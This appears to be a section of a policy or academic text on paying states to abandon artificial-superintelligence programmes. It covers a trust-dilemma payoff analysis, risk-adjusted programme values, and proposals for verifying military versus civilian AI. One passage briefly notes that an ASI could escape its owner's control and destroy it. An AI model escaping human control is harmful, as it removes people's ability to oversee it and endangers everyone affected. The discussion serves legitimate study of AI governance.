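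### A programme that endangers its owner

In the discussion so far, a state values its programme by what it would gain if the programme succeeded. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that success could be a disaster for the state that achieved it. They consider a race for artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system far better than humans at nearly all mental tasks. Supporters of such a race usually assume that ASI would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept that assumption for the sake of argument and ask what else it implies.

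A rival that expected an AI system to leave it defenseless against the system's owner might attack before the system was finished. The owner could try to work in secret, but rivals would keep up if their spies got through and would have more reason to attack otherwise. A system able to defeat a great power's armed forces could also destroy its owner if it escaped control, and a race would leave less time to prevent that. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would have enough power to overturn a democracy.

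Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the race as a *trust dilemma*, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In the payoffs their argument requires, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that its rival will do the same. (Read in the usual order, the table in their paper swaps the payoffs for racing alone and holding back alone, which would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival did.)

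In that situation, a payer may not need to buy restraint. It could instead pay for ways for each side to see that the other had stopped. This works only if the state believes that ASI would endanger it. The following table adds a risk of disaster to the earlier example of a programme worth 60. A disaster would cost the state 800.

| Chance that a working system causes disaster | Value of the programme to the state |
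|---|---|
| 0% | 60 |
| 5% | 36 |
| 10% | 12 |
| 12.5% | 0 |
| 20% | −36 |

If the true risk is 20 per cent, the state would be better off stopping without payment. But if its government believes the risk is zero, it will still refuse any offer below 60. Its refusal is sincere, and it may have told the payer everything it knows. The payer sees the same refusal it would get from a state whose programme is truly valuable. A higher offer would persuade the state to stop, but the payer would be paying it to give up something that was already harming its own interests.

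The payer could instead try to convince the state that the risk is high, but the payer has a reason to exaggerate. Persuading the state that the risk is 10 per cent instead of zero would cut the lowest price the state would accept from 60 to 12. The state should therefore be as suspicious of the warning as the payer is of the state's boasts. The warning would be especially hard to believe if the payer continued its own programme. Stopping that programme would be a costly signal that the warning was sincere.

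Katzke and Futerman also show why a state that recognises the danger might still pursue ASI. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own ASI and, if it holds back, a 20 per cent chance that China will build one. If it considers these outcomes equally bad, it will build its own. An agreement that reduced the chance of a Chinese system to less than 10 per cent would reverse that choice. The value of a programme to a state thus depends partly on what it expects its rivals to do, so paying one state for restraint might lower the price of restraint for another.

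### Telling military from civilian AI

A state's promise to stop is worth little if the payer cannot check it. In the RAND collection, Vaynman and Volpe argue that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control because military and civilian systems look much alike and both are closely connected with the rest of a country's economy and armed forces. Software that directs delivery drones can also direct a swarm of attack drones. To find out which it is for, inspectors might need to see its code, training data and plans for its use, which could reveal commercial secrets and military weaknesses.

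Nuclear inspections were easier to accept because inspecting a power station reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject an AI version of the IAEA for general-purpose models. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would require military systems to carry recognisable marks, such as special hardware or digital watermarks. This would make military AI easier to identify without stopping its development.

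Katzke and Futerman, by contrast, think that an ASI project would be easy to distinguish from ordinary commercial AI and separate from the rest of the economy, so inspectors could check that a state had not started one. Their view seems most plausible for a huge, secret government project. It is less convincing if a company reaches a dangerous level by steadily improving its commercial models, and commercial companies built the leading models in 2026.

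A payer can avoid part of the problem by paying for a ban on all frontier development, because inspectors would then not need to tell a military model from a civilian one. Brundage doubts that signs visible from outside a data centre would reveal what its computers were doing. He suggests that inspectors account for how a country uses its computing power and try to reduce the amount left unexplained. This is possible in principle because each chip can do only so many calculations a second and a few suppliers make the most advanced ones.

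Paying a state to give up its whole programme costs more than paying it to give up only the military uses. Suppose a working system would be worth 160 to the state, 120 from civilian uses and 40 from military ones, and the programme has an even chance of success. The state would lose 20 by giving up only the military uses, so it would accept a payment of 20. It would lose 60 by giving up the whole programme. The payer would therefore have to spend at least 40 more for a promise it could check, and it could check that promise only while a frontier system required more chips than a state could hide.
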